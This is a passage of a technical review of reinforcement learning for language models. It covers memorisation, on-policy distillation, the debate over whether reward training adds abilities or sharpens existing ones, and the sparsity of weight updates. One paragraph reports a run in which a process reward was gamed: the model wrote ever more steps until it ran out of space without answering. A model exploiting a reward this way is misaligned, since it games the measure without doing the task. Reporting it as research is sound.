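Morris and colleagues hypothesize that SFT did badly with few parameters because most of the bits in a text don't concern the task, while the few bits in a verdict do. A worked solution of 500 tokens might carry 500 bits, many of which determine whether it begins with "Let" or "We have", what it calls its variables and where it breaks its lines. The next-token loss weights all these bits equally. In reinforcement learning, features that don't affect success appear in both good and bad rollouts, so their effects cancel over many samples while those of useful features add up.

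The comparison doesn't isolate the cause, because the SFT answers were also fixed and came from another source. The next-token loss can't be the cause on its own either. REINFORCE without a baseline makes the same update as next-token training on correct answers freshly sampled from the model, so incidental wording would obscure the signal equally in both. A single rewarded rollout raises the probability of all its incidental phrases. The hypothesis is more plausible if the main advantage comes from resampling, because fresh answers vary the wording that a fixed answer repeats in every epoch.

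A simpler explanation is that the pretrained model is already close to one that earns high reward. If it uses a good method in 1% of its attempts, 6.6 bits are enough to select that method, though describing it from scratch might take millions. Morris and colleagues similarly suggest that the knowledge is already in the weights and that training mostly changes the style, for instance by making answers longer. This would also explain why reinforcement learning on a pretrained model is fast, while learning a game from a random start can take an enormous number of attempts. The two explanations are compatible, and the speed of training alone isn't evidence for one over the other.

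More generally, bits received are a poor measure of capability gained. *Verification with Transfer* (2026) notes, in a more theoretical setting, that a learner may not be able to use the information it receives. An encrypted book contains as much information as the original but is useless to a reader without the key. A learner can also gain a lot of capability from data that adds little or no information. The rules of Go fit on a page, and the result of every game that a program plays against itself follows from the rules and its own moves. To a reader with unlimited computing power, the results would add nothing to the rules, yet programs have learned superhuman play from those results.

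### What models memorise

Tan, Du and Feng directly measured how much information an adapter can store by training it on sequences of random tokens, which a model can predict better than chance only by storing them. LoRA adapters on a small model held 2.0 to 3.4 bits per trained parameter.

They then trained the same kind of adapter on Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct with SFT and with GRPO. On three-digit addition, both methods raised accuracy from 77% to about 95%. They measured memorisation by comparing how well each model predicted its training answers and unseen answers, correcting for differences in difficulty. The SFT adapter stored about 193 bits specific to its 2,000 training examples, and the GRPO adapter stored about 57. The GRPO adapter stored some because the model already gave the right answer in most of its samples, and each rewarded sample contains the whole answer.

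The contrast was sharper for secrets the model could not work out. Training questions such as "What is the code of user80400?" had random two-digit or eight-digit numbers as answers. SFT stored 92% of the information in the two-digit codes and 60% in the eight-digit codes, while GRPO stored none of either. During GRPO, the model never sampled a correct eight-digit number, as expected from the pass-rate argument.

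The two-digit codes also show that GRPO can learn far less than the ceiling allows. For each code that appeared 64 times in the training set, the model made 1,536 guesses, of which between 0 and 10 were right. One right guess is enough to identify a code, so a perfect learner would have known it from then on. But for the code that the model guessed correctly ten times, the number of bits needed to encode it fell by only 0.48. These results come from one small model and two artificial tasks.

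### Denser rewards

A rollout yields at most one bit when its only reward is a pass or fail at the end. If each of its $T$ tokens got its own binary reward, the limit would be $T$ bits. A *process reward* scores each step of the reasoning, so its limit lies between these two.

Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* describes a method that rewards each token separately, which can help locate an error in a way that a single reward for the whole answer can't. The model being trained, called the student, writes an answer, and a stronger teacher model computes the probability of each token given the tokens before it. The reward for each token is the teacher's log probability minus the student's. In one wrong answer to a trick question, the tokens that began the mistaken line of reasoning received the heaviest penalties. The wrong final answer received almost no penalty because it was predictable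 from the preceding tokens.

On-policy distillation can require much less compute than reinforcement learning or SFT. The Qwen3 developers report that reinforcement learning raised an 8-billion-parameter model's score on the AIME 2024 competition from 55.0% to 67.6% in 17,920 processor-hours, while on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4% in 1,800. In its replication, Thinking Machines reached 70% with 9 to 30 times less compute than it estimated further SFT would need. These comparisons exclude the compute used to train the teacher, which must already be better at the task than the student.

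But more bits per rollout don't guarantee a better result. The reward in distillation measures agreement with the teacher, and the blog post *SFT, RL, and On-Policy Distillation Through a Distributional Lens* warns that some of the largest disagreements may be only about style. Gernitis compared three rewards in otherwise identical runs. Accuracy reached about 52% with a reward based on whether the final answer was correct, and about 43% with distillation, which provides far more bits. The teacher's usual answers were about twice as long as the runs allowed, which may have disadvantaged distillation.

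The process reward reached about 48% and then collapsed to zero. It added up plausibility scores for each step without checking the answer, so the model wrote more and more steps until it ran out of space before answering. *Beyond GRPO and On-Policy Distillation* (Xu, Sang and colleagues, 2026) recommends sparse rewards for models that can discover better behaviour by exploring, and dense supervision from a teacher for passing that behaviour on to another model.

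Gernitis also tested whether denser rewards need larger adapters, as the count seems to imply. Rank-1 adapters did about as well as full fine-tuning with all three rewards, and Gernitis concludes that the link between information and capacity is false. But the runs were too short to show that, because they produced at most 2.5 million tokens. Even at one useful bit per token, the densest reward would have supplied only about enough information to fill a rank-1 adapter, which can hold roughly 2 million bits on a model of this size according to measurements by Tan and colleagues.

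## Whether reward training adds abilities or makes existing ones more likely

If a few thousand judgments of its answers can raise a model's accuracy sharply, the model probably had most of the necessary ability already. Researchers disagree about whether reward training can also add new abilities. Some conclude that it only raises the probability of solutions the model could already find, while others report trained models that solve problems the base model could not. If the first group is right, pretraining limits what reward training can achieve.

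### What repeated reweighting can do

Reward training reweights the model's own samples, so it can't reinforce an output that never comes up. It is tempting to conclude that it can't add anything, but small reweightings compound. Suppose a model answers a prompt with one of two strategies, A and B, which succeed at rates $s_A$ and $s_B$. If developers keep only the correct outputs and the model fits them exactly, each round multiplies the odds of the strategies by the ratio of their success rates:

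$$\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{new}}(B)} = \frac{s_A}{s_B} \cdot \frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)}$$

If one strategy succeeds twice as often as another, each round of reward-weighted training doubles its odds against the other, so 20 rounds take those odds from one in a million to about even. But training can only reinforce a strategy that has been sampled, and in a run with 16 samples for each of 10,000 prompts, a one-in-a-million output has only about a 15% chance of appearing.

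Learning also carries over between prompts, because the model uses the same parameters for all of them. Suppose a hard problem takes ten steps and the model gets each step right 30% of the time. It then solves the whole problem about six times in a million attempts, so training on that problem alone would almost never produce a reward to learn from. If practice on easier problems raises the success rate for each step to 80%, the model solves the hard problem 11% of the time. Before the practice, the model could already do each step some of the time, but 256 attempts at the whole problem would almost certainly all have failed. Whether the improvement counts as a new ability depends on how low a success rate must be before we say the model lacks the ability.

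### What pass@k can and cannot show

In practice, researchers use pass@k to judge whether reinforcement learning has added abilities or made existing ones more likely. If training raises pass@1 but not pass@k at large $k$, they call the change *sharpening*. If it also raises pass@k at large $k$, they take this as a sign that the model can solve more problems. With hundreds of attempts, a model will almost certainly solve any problem on which its pass rate is above a few percent, so becoming more reliable on that problem barely changes the score.

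But a model that fails every attempt may still have a pass rate above zero. If it solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts on average, it has only a 2.5% chance of solving it within 256. Lucky guesses can also inflate the score. Answers to AIME problems are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model guessing at random would find the right one within 256 attempts about 23% of the time.

*What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) points out that when output length is limited, a higher score can come from finishing in time more often, answering more reliably or solving new problems. It therefore counts a gain as new knowledge only if the base model finishes all eight of its samples on a problem and gets every one wrong. This excludes problems the base model failed only because its answers were too long, but a model that solves a problem 10% of the time would still get all eight samples wrong 43% of the time.

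A small net change in overall pass@k can also hide larger gains and losses on individual problems. In the experiments of *Flat-RLVR* (2026), the model trained with GRPO lost 6.3% of the problems that the base model could solve and gained 5.4% that the base model couldn't.

### Evidence for sharpening

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) makes the best-known case for sharpening. For mathematics, the study compared Llama 3.1 8B and several sizes of Qwen2.5 with versions that other researchers had trained by RLVR. All the models got the same prompts, without worked examples, and could write up to 16,384 tokens per answer.

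The trained models did better on the first attempt, but on every benchmark the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of university-level science and mathematics questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points after 128 attempts. Base models eventually overtook even the trained models that started nearly 30 points ahead on AIME. The same happened in programming, where guesses almost never pass every test, and on questions about images.

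To check for lucky guesses in mathematics, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to problems that a model solved less than 5% of the time. The base model solved 25 such problems on GSM8K, and it reached the answer by valid reasoning at least once on 24 of them. The trained model also solved 25, 23 of them with valid reasoning at least once. The base model's successes were therefore about as genuine as the trained model's, at least on this small and fairly easy sample.

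Yue and colleagues also found that pass@256 fell during training while pass@1 rose. Six reinforcement learning algorithms gave similar results, and all left pass@1 far below the base model's pass@256. Supervised training on a stronger model's solutions did expand the range of problems the student could solve. This fits the reweighting argument, which doesn't apply to training on another model's text. Yue and colleagues limit their conclusion to current methods and suggest that longer training or interaction with an environment might change the result.

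In *What Broke & Why*, Verma reports a much smaller test. After 200 steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics, Qwen3-14B's pass@1 on 30 problems had risen by 2.1 points, and its pass@64 had fallen from 66.7% to 63.3%. The trained model solved none of the ten problems the base model had failed. Verma cancelled a planned longer run because of this result and calls it decisive for this setup. But the fall in pass@64 is only one problem, from 20 solved to 19. The small rise in pass@1 also suggests that the run taught the model little, so the result is weak evidence about what more successful training would do.

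Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning*, found 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B answered incorrectly before reinforcement learning and correctly after it. When they sampled the base model 64 times on each problem, it solved all 29.

This result is weaker evidence than it seems, because the way the problems were selected made it likely. A problem counted as wrong if the base model failed it under *greedy decoding*, which picks the most probable token at every step and gives a single answer. When sampling, the base model already solved these problems 23.5% of the time on average, and it solved 91% of them within 16 attempts. Greedy failures are therefore a poor measure of what a model can't do, and the test provides little evidence about problems that are truly hard for the model.

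Du and colleagues also separated reasoning from formatting in a second model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. Short training mostly taught it to put answers in the required format, so accuracy rose much more under a strict grader than under a lenient one that ignored formatting. After they continued training for 2,000 steps beyond an apparent plateau, accuracy under the lenient grader rose from 30.0% to 40.8%. The longer run improved the answers as well as their format, but this doesn't show whether the base model could have found the same solutions with more attempts.

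### Intervening on the base model's choices

Pass@k compares finished models, so it can't identify which changes in behaviour produce the gain. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO on mathematics, which raised pass@1 on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. To test which changes in behaviour could explain this gain, they altered the base model's output during generation and measured how much of the gain each alteration recovered.

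One candidate was *power sampling*, a form of sharpening that uses no information about correctness. It draws whole answers in proportion to the fourth power of their probability under the base model. In the three-answer example, where A, B and C have probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, this raises A to 99.3% and lowers B to 0.7%. Sharpening helps here if A is right but hurts if only B is. On MATH-500, a selection of 500 problems from MATH, power sampling raised pass@1 from 71.1% to 73.5%, compared with 84.4% after reinforcement learning. It gave no consistent gain on AIME, where the base model's most likely answer is usually wrong.

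A second intervention raised pass@1 to 18.4%, recovering 90.5% of the gain. At each position, the researchers compared the most probable next token under the base and trained models. When the tokens matched, the base model sampled as usual. When they differed, which happened at about 4% of positions, the researchers inserted the trained model's choice.

In these runs, the trained model always started with the word "Alright", and forcing the base model to start with it recovered 35% of the gain. Later choices mattered more. Also using the trained model's tokens wherever the two models later disagreed raised pass@1 by another 5.2 points. Using the base model's own top choice at those positions instead added only 1.5 points, so the benefit came mainly from which tokens the trained model chose.

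The useful choices are hard to reduce to a rule. Reinforcement learning made the model write "Wait" far more often, usually before checking its work. But forcing "Wait" into the base model's answers at fixed places cut pass@1 to 4.5%. In a sample of successful answers, three quarters of the inserted tokens were ordinary wording changes.

In a typical answer, 4% is about 250 tokens. None of them was the base model's first choice, so each had a probability of at most one half under that model. The base model's chance of making all 250 choices is therefore below $2^{-250}$. Most of the changes probably didn't affect the result, and many other wordings would also have worked. Still, many small changes in preference can together produce text that the base model would never write in practice.

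The researchers also measured coverage, with 512 samples per problem from each of the two models and 256 from the combination:

| | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@64 | pass@128 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.3% | 31.0% | 43.3% | 52.5% | 61.6% |
| After reinforcement learning | 19.8% | 39.4% | 51.9% | 57.1% | 61.4% |
| Base model with the trained model's choices | 19.0% | 41.7% | 54.7% | 61.0% | 67.5% |

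The trained model's lead disappears at 256 attempts, much as Yue and colleagues would predict. The combined system still solves significantly more problems than the trained model, but its lead over the base model is just short of statistical significance. Choosing one of the two models at random for each answer gave only 61.5%, so the improvement came from combining them within an answer.

The trained model seems to have learned useful choices, but its own pass@256 appears to understate their value because the model also lost variety. In 16 answers to the same problem, the base model produced 15.6 different openings on average, the trained model 3.2 and the combination 9.7. Zhang and colleagues note that they haven't shown that the trained model creates solutions unavailable to the base model, or that lost variety causes the difference in coverage.

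### Task reward compared with sharpening

*Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie, 2026) compared mechanical sharpening with task reward using the same training procedure, REINFORCE with eight samples per prompt. In the task-reward run, a correct answer received a reward of 1. In the sharpening run, the reward was the answer's log-probability under the base model, so training favoured answers that were already likely under that model.

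Two further objectives added a KL penalty towards the base distribution raised to a power $\alpha$, with or without the task reward. With both, the optimum is

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y)^{\alpha}\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Here $\alpha$ controls the sharpening and a smaller $\beta$ gives correctness more influence.

The largest model they tested was Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, which trained for 1,000 steps. The table gives pass@1 followed by pass@16 on three competitions:

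| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.5 / 45.6 | 27.6 / 40.0 | 9.4 / 21.1 |
| Sharpening, best checkpoint | 35.4 / 60.0 | 28.5 / 53.3 | 13.6 / 30.0 |
| Sharpening, final checkpoint | 12.0 / 23.3 | 19.9 / 25.6 | 4.9 / 10.0 |
| Task reward, final checkpoint | 40.9 / 66.7 | 32.2 / 52.2 | 16.6 / 32.2 |

Sharpening helped at first, but then performance collapsed. The reward kept rising throughout, so the optimiser was working and the problem was the objective. Every additional token lowers the probability of the whole answer, so short answers tend to score higher. A one-token answer with a probability of 0.01 scores higher than a 500-token solution whose tokens each have a probability of 0.99, because $0.99^{500}$ is only about 0.007. Computing the reward over a fixed length instead raised Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct's final score on MATH-500 from 19.6% to 60.0%.

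The experiment shows that rewarding correct answers gives a model information that its own probabilities don't contain. With strong sharpening ($\alpha = 4$), Llama 3.2 3B's final pass@1 on MATH-500 was 9.2% without task reward, 34.6% with a moderate weight on it, and 50.2% with a large weight.

The rise in pass@16 is less convincing as evidence of new abilities, because making existing solutions more likely can also raise pass@16. Sharpening at its best checkpoint used only the base model's own probabilities and a choice of when to stop, yet it accounted for most of the rise and slightly exceeded task reward on AIME 2025. On MATH-500, task reward raised the pass@16 of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct only from 87.5% to 87.9%.

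### Search agents

Most of this evidence concerns single answers to mathematics problems. *KARL* (2026), from Databricks, studies agents that search large document collections over many steps. The researchers trained GLM 4.5 Air, an open model, to write biomedical reports from retrieved abstracts. The model generated its own training questions and attempts, trained on a large batch of them, and repeated the process three times. Its average score on held-out questions rose from 66.0 to 85.0.

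Because reports earn partial marks, the measure used was *max@k*, the best score among $k$ attempts. Each round of training raised it at every $k$ up to 16. After three rounds, the trained agent's best score in two attempts was higher than the original agent's best in 16. Training only on these reports also raised scores on two quite different search tasks, from 45.9 to 50.8 on finding complete lists of entities and from 52.9 to 56.7 on technical questions about software.

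The researchers trained another agent to identify people, places and things from a set of clues, and tracked its success on individual training questions over a round of training. They excluded from training all questions that the original model always or never solved. Of the questions that the original model had failed in all 16 attempts, the trained agent solved 37.2% at least some of the time. Of the questions that the original model had always solved, the trained agent became less reliable at 6.4%, and there were none that it could no longer solve.

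The researchers regard this as direct evidence of new abilities, but some of it could be chance. If the original model solves a question 3% of the time, it has a 61% chance of failing 16 attempts and a 39% chance of succeeding at least once in the next 16, even without further training. Only a second set of samples from the original model could separate chance from new abilities. Greater reliability, not chance, explains why a third of the partly solved questions became fully solved.

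Some of the improvement also came from finishing within the step limit. The original model often used all 200 search steps without reaching an answer. After one round of training, the median number of steps per attempt fell from 50 to 20. When steps are limited, an agent that searches more efficiently is more capable in practice, even if the original model could eventually have found the same documents.

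### A curriculum with a teacher

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to extend the range of problems a model can solve. They targeted problems just beyond the model's ability, from which it learns nothing under GRPO because every sample fails.

Their method has three rounds. In each, they sample the current model up to 256 times per problem to find out how hard each problem is. A teacher then writes solutions to 20 problems, ten that the model solves only after many attempts and ten that it just fails to solve. After brief SFT on these solutions, GRPO continues on problems of suitable difficulty. The table shows pass@256, averaged over AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH-500:

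| Starting model | Before training | Ordinary RLVR | Curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.6% | 48.6% | 64.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 65.1% | 66.3% | 73.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.4% | 56.6% | 59.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 49.0% | 34.0% | 56.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 35.0% | 36.9% | 40.8% |

The curriculum raised pass@256 by 9.8 points on average, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5. Across the five models, the original versions failed 538 problems within 256 attempts. The curriculum versions solved 226 of these but failed 38 that the originals solved. The originals would also have solved some of the 538 if sampled again, but chance alone would not produce such a large difference between gains and losses.

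These gains come partly from the teacher, which supplied solutions that the models could not find. The main comparison doesn't include a model that received those solutions without reinforcement learning, so it can't separate the teacher's contribution from that of reward. Some of the starting scores are also puzzling. The DeepSeek model was built for long mathematical reasoning, yet it solved none of the AIME 2024 problems on the first attempt and only 16.7% within 256 attempts. Answers cut off at a length limit would explain this, in which case some of the new solutions may reflect shorter answers rather than better reasoning.

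Ordinary RLVR's effect on coverage can depend on the model. On the same data, it raised coverage by 14 points for Qwen3-8B and lowered it by 15 for Llama, an average change of −0.5 points.

### Amplifying rare solutions in the training data

*How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues, 2025) offers a theory of how a model can gain, during reinforcement learning, an ability that was almost invisible before. Its main example is parity, where the input is a list of numbers, each 1 or −1, and the answer is their product. For a long list, it is extremely hard for a network to learn to compute the product in one step, but easy for it to learn to multiply one number at a time.

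A fraction $p$ of the pretraining examples show every intermediate product, and the rest give only the final one. A model trained on this mixture soon learns to write a long, correct answer with probability $p$. Otherwise it writes a short guess, which is right half the time.

Under greedy decoding, the long answers may never appear. Every long answer starts by copying the first number in the list, and by luck half of the short answers start with the same number. Once the model has written it, the probabilities of continuing and of stopping are

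$$P(\text{continue}) = \frac{2p}{1+p}, \qquad P(\text{stop}) = \frac{1-p}{1+p}$$

Continuing is more likely than stopping only if $p > 1/3$. Below that, the model always stops after one number, and its accuracy is no better than chance. In experiments with 50 numbers and $p = 0.25$, a small transformer's accuracy was still at chance after more than ten million examples.

Reward then changes the mixture. Long answers are always right and short ones half the time, so each round of training on the model's correct outputs doubles the odds of a long answer, just as the formula for two strategies predicts:

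$$p_{\text{new}} = \frac{p}{p + (1-p)/2} = \frac{2p}{1+p}$$

Starting from $p = 0.25$, one round raises $p$ to 0.4, which is above the threshold. Starting from $p = 0.001$, passing the threshold takes only nine rounds. The model's answers grow longer and greedy accuracy jumps to 100%, although length is not part of the reward. Tsilivis and colleagues prove this for a simplified linear model with a reward that checks the whole chain of steps. In the transformer experiments, checking only the final answer was generally enough, but reinforcement learning could fail if it began too early in pretraining.

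Reward training took the model from guessing to perfect accuracy in its usual behaviour, but taught it nothing new by the pass@k standard, since it already wrote a correct long answer a quarter of the time. Both descriptions are accurate, and much of the dispute over larger models likewise comes from applying these different standards.

The researchers also trained small transformers to multiply whole numbers, showing the full working in only some examples. When a quarter of the five-digit examples included the working, greedy accuracy rose from about 0% to 100% during reinforcement learning. When a tenth of the seven-digit examples included it, the model never learned to write out the working during pretraining, and reinforcement learning also failed.

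The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on school arithmetic in which only 5% of the examples included the reasoning. Reinforcement learning quickly raised its accuracy to that of a model fine-tuned only on examples with full reasoning. Accuracy then rose further, and the solutions no longer resembled the fine-tuning examples. The researchers suggest that the model was by then drawing on its original pretraining data.

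### Why the results conflict

Much of the disagreement comes from how many attempts each study allows. *KARL* stops at 16 attempts, as do Mittal and colleagues, while Yue and colleagues find that base models often need tens or hundreds to catch up. In the Qwen3-4B pair that Zhang and colleagues tested, the trained model leads by more than eight points at 16 attempts but has no lead at 256, which fits both sets of results. The base models in the two studies that stop at 16 might also catch up with more attempts. Still, 16 is closer to the number of attempts users can realistically run, so an improvement at that scale has practical value whatever happens at 256.

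Coverage also depends on the training objective. Giving hard problems more weight can protect it, as when MaxRL beat the base model's pass@k in most of its language-model tests. The combined system of Zhang and colleagues suggests that better choices don't have to come with lost variety, so accuracy can rise without narrowing coverage.

Tasks differ in how much room they leave for improvement. If a base model already solves nearly 90% of a test's problems within 16 attempts, training can show little except greater reliability. Harder competitions leave more room. Long agent tasks may leave the most, because a small improvement at each step compounds over the whole attempt, as in the ten-step example.

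The effect of longer training seems to depend on the supply of problems. Yue and colleagues saw coverage fall as training went on, while the search agents kept improving over three rounds. This may be because the agents received new questions each round, selected so that the current model solved them only some of the time. With a fixed list, fewer problems stay in that range as training continues, and the updates mostly reinforce already common solutions. Verma notes that methods designed for much longer training, with more varied tasks and periodic resets of the reference model, remain untested in that setup.

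Earlier exposure to solutions may matter most. Training without it failed on seven-digit multiplication, and the curriculum experiments suggest that a small amount, supplied by the teacher's solutions, may be enough. Differences in exposure could also explain why ordinary RLVR helped Qwen3-8B and harmed Llama, but outsiders can't check this because the developers haven't published the models' pretraining data.

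## What changes in the weights and internal features

Several groups have compared models' weights before and after training and found that reward training seems to leave most of them exactly the same, while SFT changes nearly all of them. The size of this difference depends heavily on what counts as a change.

### The case for a small subnetwork

*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared ten models from several families, including Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek, before and after reward or preference training. The training covered seven methods, including PPO, GRPO and DPO. It left between 68.5% and 96.0% of the weights unchanged, where a weight counted as unchanged if it moved by no more than 10⁻⁵. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero, 86.0% of the weights were unchanged after more than 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning.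 SFT left only 6–15% unchanged.

The changed weights were spread across the layers, and nearly every weight matrix had a similar share of them. The update matrices had on average more than 99% of the highest possible rank, meaning that they contained almost as many independent directions as their size allows. A rank-1 adapter often works about as well in reinforcement learning, although its update to each matrix has only one independent direction. Tiny scattered changes are enough to produce full rank, so we can infer little from it about which changes matter.

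The researchers then repeated each run from the start, training only the weights that had changed by the end of the original run and freezing the rest. With DPO, the retrained model averaged 41.9% on a set of tests, compared with 40.3% for the original run. With PRIME, a reinforcement learning method that also rewards reasoning steps, it scored 72.2% on MATH-500, compared with 69.8%. For DPO, 94.0% of the retrained model's weights matched those from the full run, and for PRIME, 90.5% did. At a tolerance of 10⁻⁴, all the weights matched for both methods.

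The test scores are good evidence that the frozen weights weren't needed. The evidence that training recovers nearly the same model is weaker, because the frozen weights match almost automatically. If these runs changed as many weights as the published DPO and PRIME models, about a third of the retrained weights in the DPO run and two fifths in the PRIME run did not match. The wider tolerance is also very loose. At these runs' learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, the usual optimiser, Adam, needs about 200 steps in the same direction to move a weight by 10⁻⁴. Many of the untrained model's weights would therefore probably match too.

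### How rounding hides small changes

Developers usually run language models in bfloat16 (bf16), a 16-bit number format with only two or three significant digits. Near 0.02, neighbouring bf16 values are about 0.00012 apart, so a weight of 0.02 has to move by about 0.00006 before it rounds to a different value. At a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶, which is typical of reinforcement learning, Adam takes about 20 steps in the same direction to move the weight that far.

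In *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) report that in GRPO runs on five models, about 99% of the weights had a nonzero gradient at each step, yet about 99% kept the same bf16 value. The small changes add up in a 32-bit copy of the weights that training software keeps. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) likewise reports that an update can be nearly dense in 32 bits while about 99% of the bf16 values stay the same. Developers can therefore send only the changed values to the machines that generate rollouts, which for a 7-billion-parameter model means sending 140 megabytes instead of 14 gigabytes.

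When Shenfeld and colleagues repeated their training in 32-bit precision, the models performed identically, but the sparsity of the weight updates vanished. *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) kept bf16 but raised the learning rate, and most of the sparsity disappeared. *Understanding LLM Parameter Update Sparsity through the Lens of Fisher* (Zhang, Mukherjee and Peng, 2026), citing *Do We Need Adam?* (2026), reports that the choice of optimiser also strongly affects sparsity.

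A fixed tolerance of 10⁻⁵ further distorts the count of unchanged weights. For weights near 0.001, neighbouring bf16 values are only about 0.000008 apart, so a weight can move to the next value and still count as unchanged. Lowering the tolerance to 10⁻⁸ cut the unchanged share from 96.0% to 71.8% in one model that Mukherjee and colleagues examined, and from 80.8% to 52.5% in another.

Zhu and colleagues avoided this problem by testing whether the bf16 value itself had changed. They found that 36–92% of weights were unchanged after reinforcement learning and 0.6–18.8% after SFT. Two of their models started from Qwen3-14B-Base and reached similar mathematics scores, but 68.3% of weights were unchanged in the one trained with reinforcement learning and 18.8% in the one trained with SFT. The gap therefore remains under a better measurement, but reinforcement learning typically uses lower learning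 rates than SFT, which would leave more bf16 values unchanged even if nothing else differed.

Verma used a much coarser threshold, counting a weight as changed only if it moved by more than 1% of the standard deviation of the original weights, and concluded that there is no distinct subnetwork. No weight met this threshold in either a full fine-tune of a 14-billion-parameter model or a LoRA run on a 32-billion-parameter model. Relative to the size of the original weights, the overall change was 0.00101% for the full fine-tune and 0.000145% for the LoRA run. The true values may be a hundred times larger, because Verma's figures for separate parts of the models have similar digits but no percent sign. In either case, the full fine-tune moved the weights about seven times as far as the LoRA run, though it also ran for twice as many steps on a smaller model.

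This threshold is too coarse to detect the subnetwork in dispute. Even if the larger figures are right and all the movement was in 10% of the weights, those weights would typically have moved by only about 0.3% of a standard deviation, so none would have counted as changed. Verma's result shows that no weight moved far, which is compatible with the findings of Mukherjee and colleagues.

| Study | What counts as unchanged | After reward or preference training | After SFT |
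|---|---|---|---|
| Mukherjee and colleagues | Moved by at most 10⁻⁵ | 68.5–96.0% | 6–15% |
| Zhu and colleagues | Same bf16 value | 36–92% | 0.6–18.8% |
| Miahi and Belilovsky | Same bf16 value after one step | About 99% | |
| Shenfeld and colleagues | Same 32-bit value | About 0% | |
| Verma | Moved by at most 1% of a standard deviation | 100% | |

### Whether particular weights matter

Separate runs from the same model tend to change many of the same weights. When Mukherjee and colleagues varied only the random seed, about 60% of the changed weights were the same in both runs, compared with 37% expected by chance. They suggest that the pretrained model contains a partly reusable subnetwork. Rounding could also produce some of this overlap, because in every run a smaller update is enough to move a small weight to a new bf16 value.

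In *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis*, Adewuyi, Okibe and Ivanov (2026) found that training only a random 1% of the weights with RLVR matched or beat training all of them, across three models and two kinds of task. The random subsets had almost no weights in common, so many different subsets can support the same learning.

Zhang, Mukherjee and Peng found that some subsets work better than others. They ranked the weights by *Fisher information*, which is the average squared entry of the score function for a given weight:

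$$F_i = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\left(\frac{\partial \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\partial \theta_i}\right)^2\right]$$

The Fisher information of weight $i$ measures how sensitive the model's output probabilities are to that weight, and it doesn't depend on the reward. Before training, the top 1% of weights by Fisher information included 47% of the top 1% by gradient size. Qwen3-1.7B-Base was then trained on mathematics with a variant of GRPO, updating only the weights with the highest Fisher information. Updating 0.1% of the weights produced 85% of the improvement from full training, and updating 5% produced 99%. Updating random subsets of the same size produced substantially less improvement.

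That last result is hard to reconcile with the success of random subsets in the other study. The learning rate might explain the difference. A small random subset changes the outputs less at each step, so it may need larger steps, as LoRA adapters do.

The Fisher ranking is relevant to both kinds of training because of the form their gradients share. The expected gradient for weight $i$ is an average, over the model's own outputs, of an advantage $a(y)$ times the score function's entry for that weight. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality then limits its size:

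$$|g_i| \le \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[a(y)^2\big]}\; \sqrt{F_i}$$

Only the first factor depends on the training method. For reinforcement learning on one prompt, it is the standard deviation of the reward, which can't exceed 0.5 when rewards are 0 or 1. For SFT, the advantage is the implied reward minus its average, $q/\pi_\theta - 1$. If the data contain a single correct answer with probability $p$ under the model, the two factors are

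$$\text{Reinforcement learning: } \sqrt{p(1-p)} \qquad\qquad \text{SFT: } \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}$$

In the example where B is correct and has a probability of 0.2, the factor is 0.4 for reinforcement learning and 2 for SFT. Their ratio, 5, matches the ratio between the two gradients. But for an outside answer with a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰, the SFT factor is 10⁵⁰, which is too large to limit the gradient in practice. Low Fisher information therefore guarantees small expected gradients in reinforcement learning, but not in SFT on text the model would rarely write. The experiments covered reinforcement learning and on-policy distillation, so they don't test the SFT case.

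### The direction of the updates

Two equally large updates can affect a weight matrix differently. A singular value decomposition splits the matrix into simple components ordered by strength, and the strongest define its *principal directions*. Zhu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning left the principal directions and their strengths almost unchanged, while SFT altered both considerably. The weights that reinforcement learning changed also overlapped less than expected by chance with the weights that contribute most to the principal directions. They conclude that the two methods work in different regions of parameter space.

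Step size and rounding may again explain part of this. A theorem the paper uses limits how far an update can rotate the principal directions, and the limit is lower for smaller updates, regardless of their direction. Large weights also need larger changes before their bf16 values change. The overlap fell further when the researchers excluded small principal weights, as expected if rounding contributes.

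The training experiments, which updated different subsets of the weights in a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and froze the rest, are better evidence. Training only the half of the weights that contributed most to the principal directions worked worst. Training the other half plus the small weights from the first half, about 70% of the total, closely followed full training. PiSSA, a LoRA variant that starts from the principal directions, gave no clear gain over ordinary LoRA and often collapsed at higher learning rates. Rounding could still have contributed to the poor result from training only the principal weights, since many of them are large.

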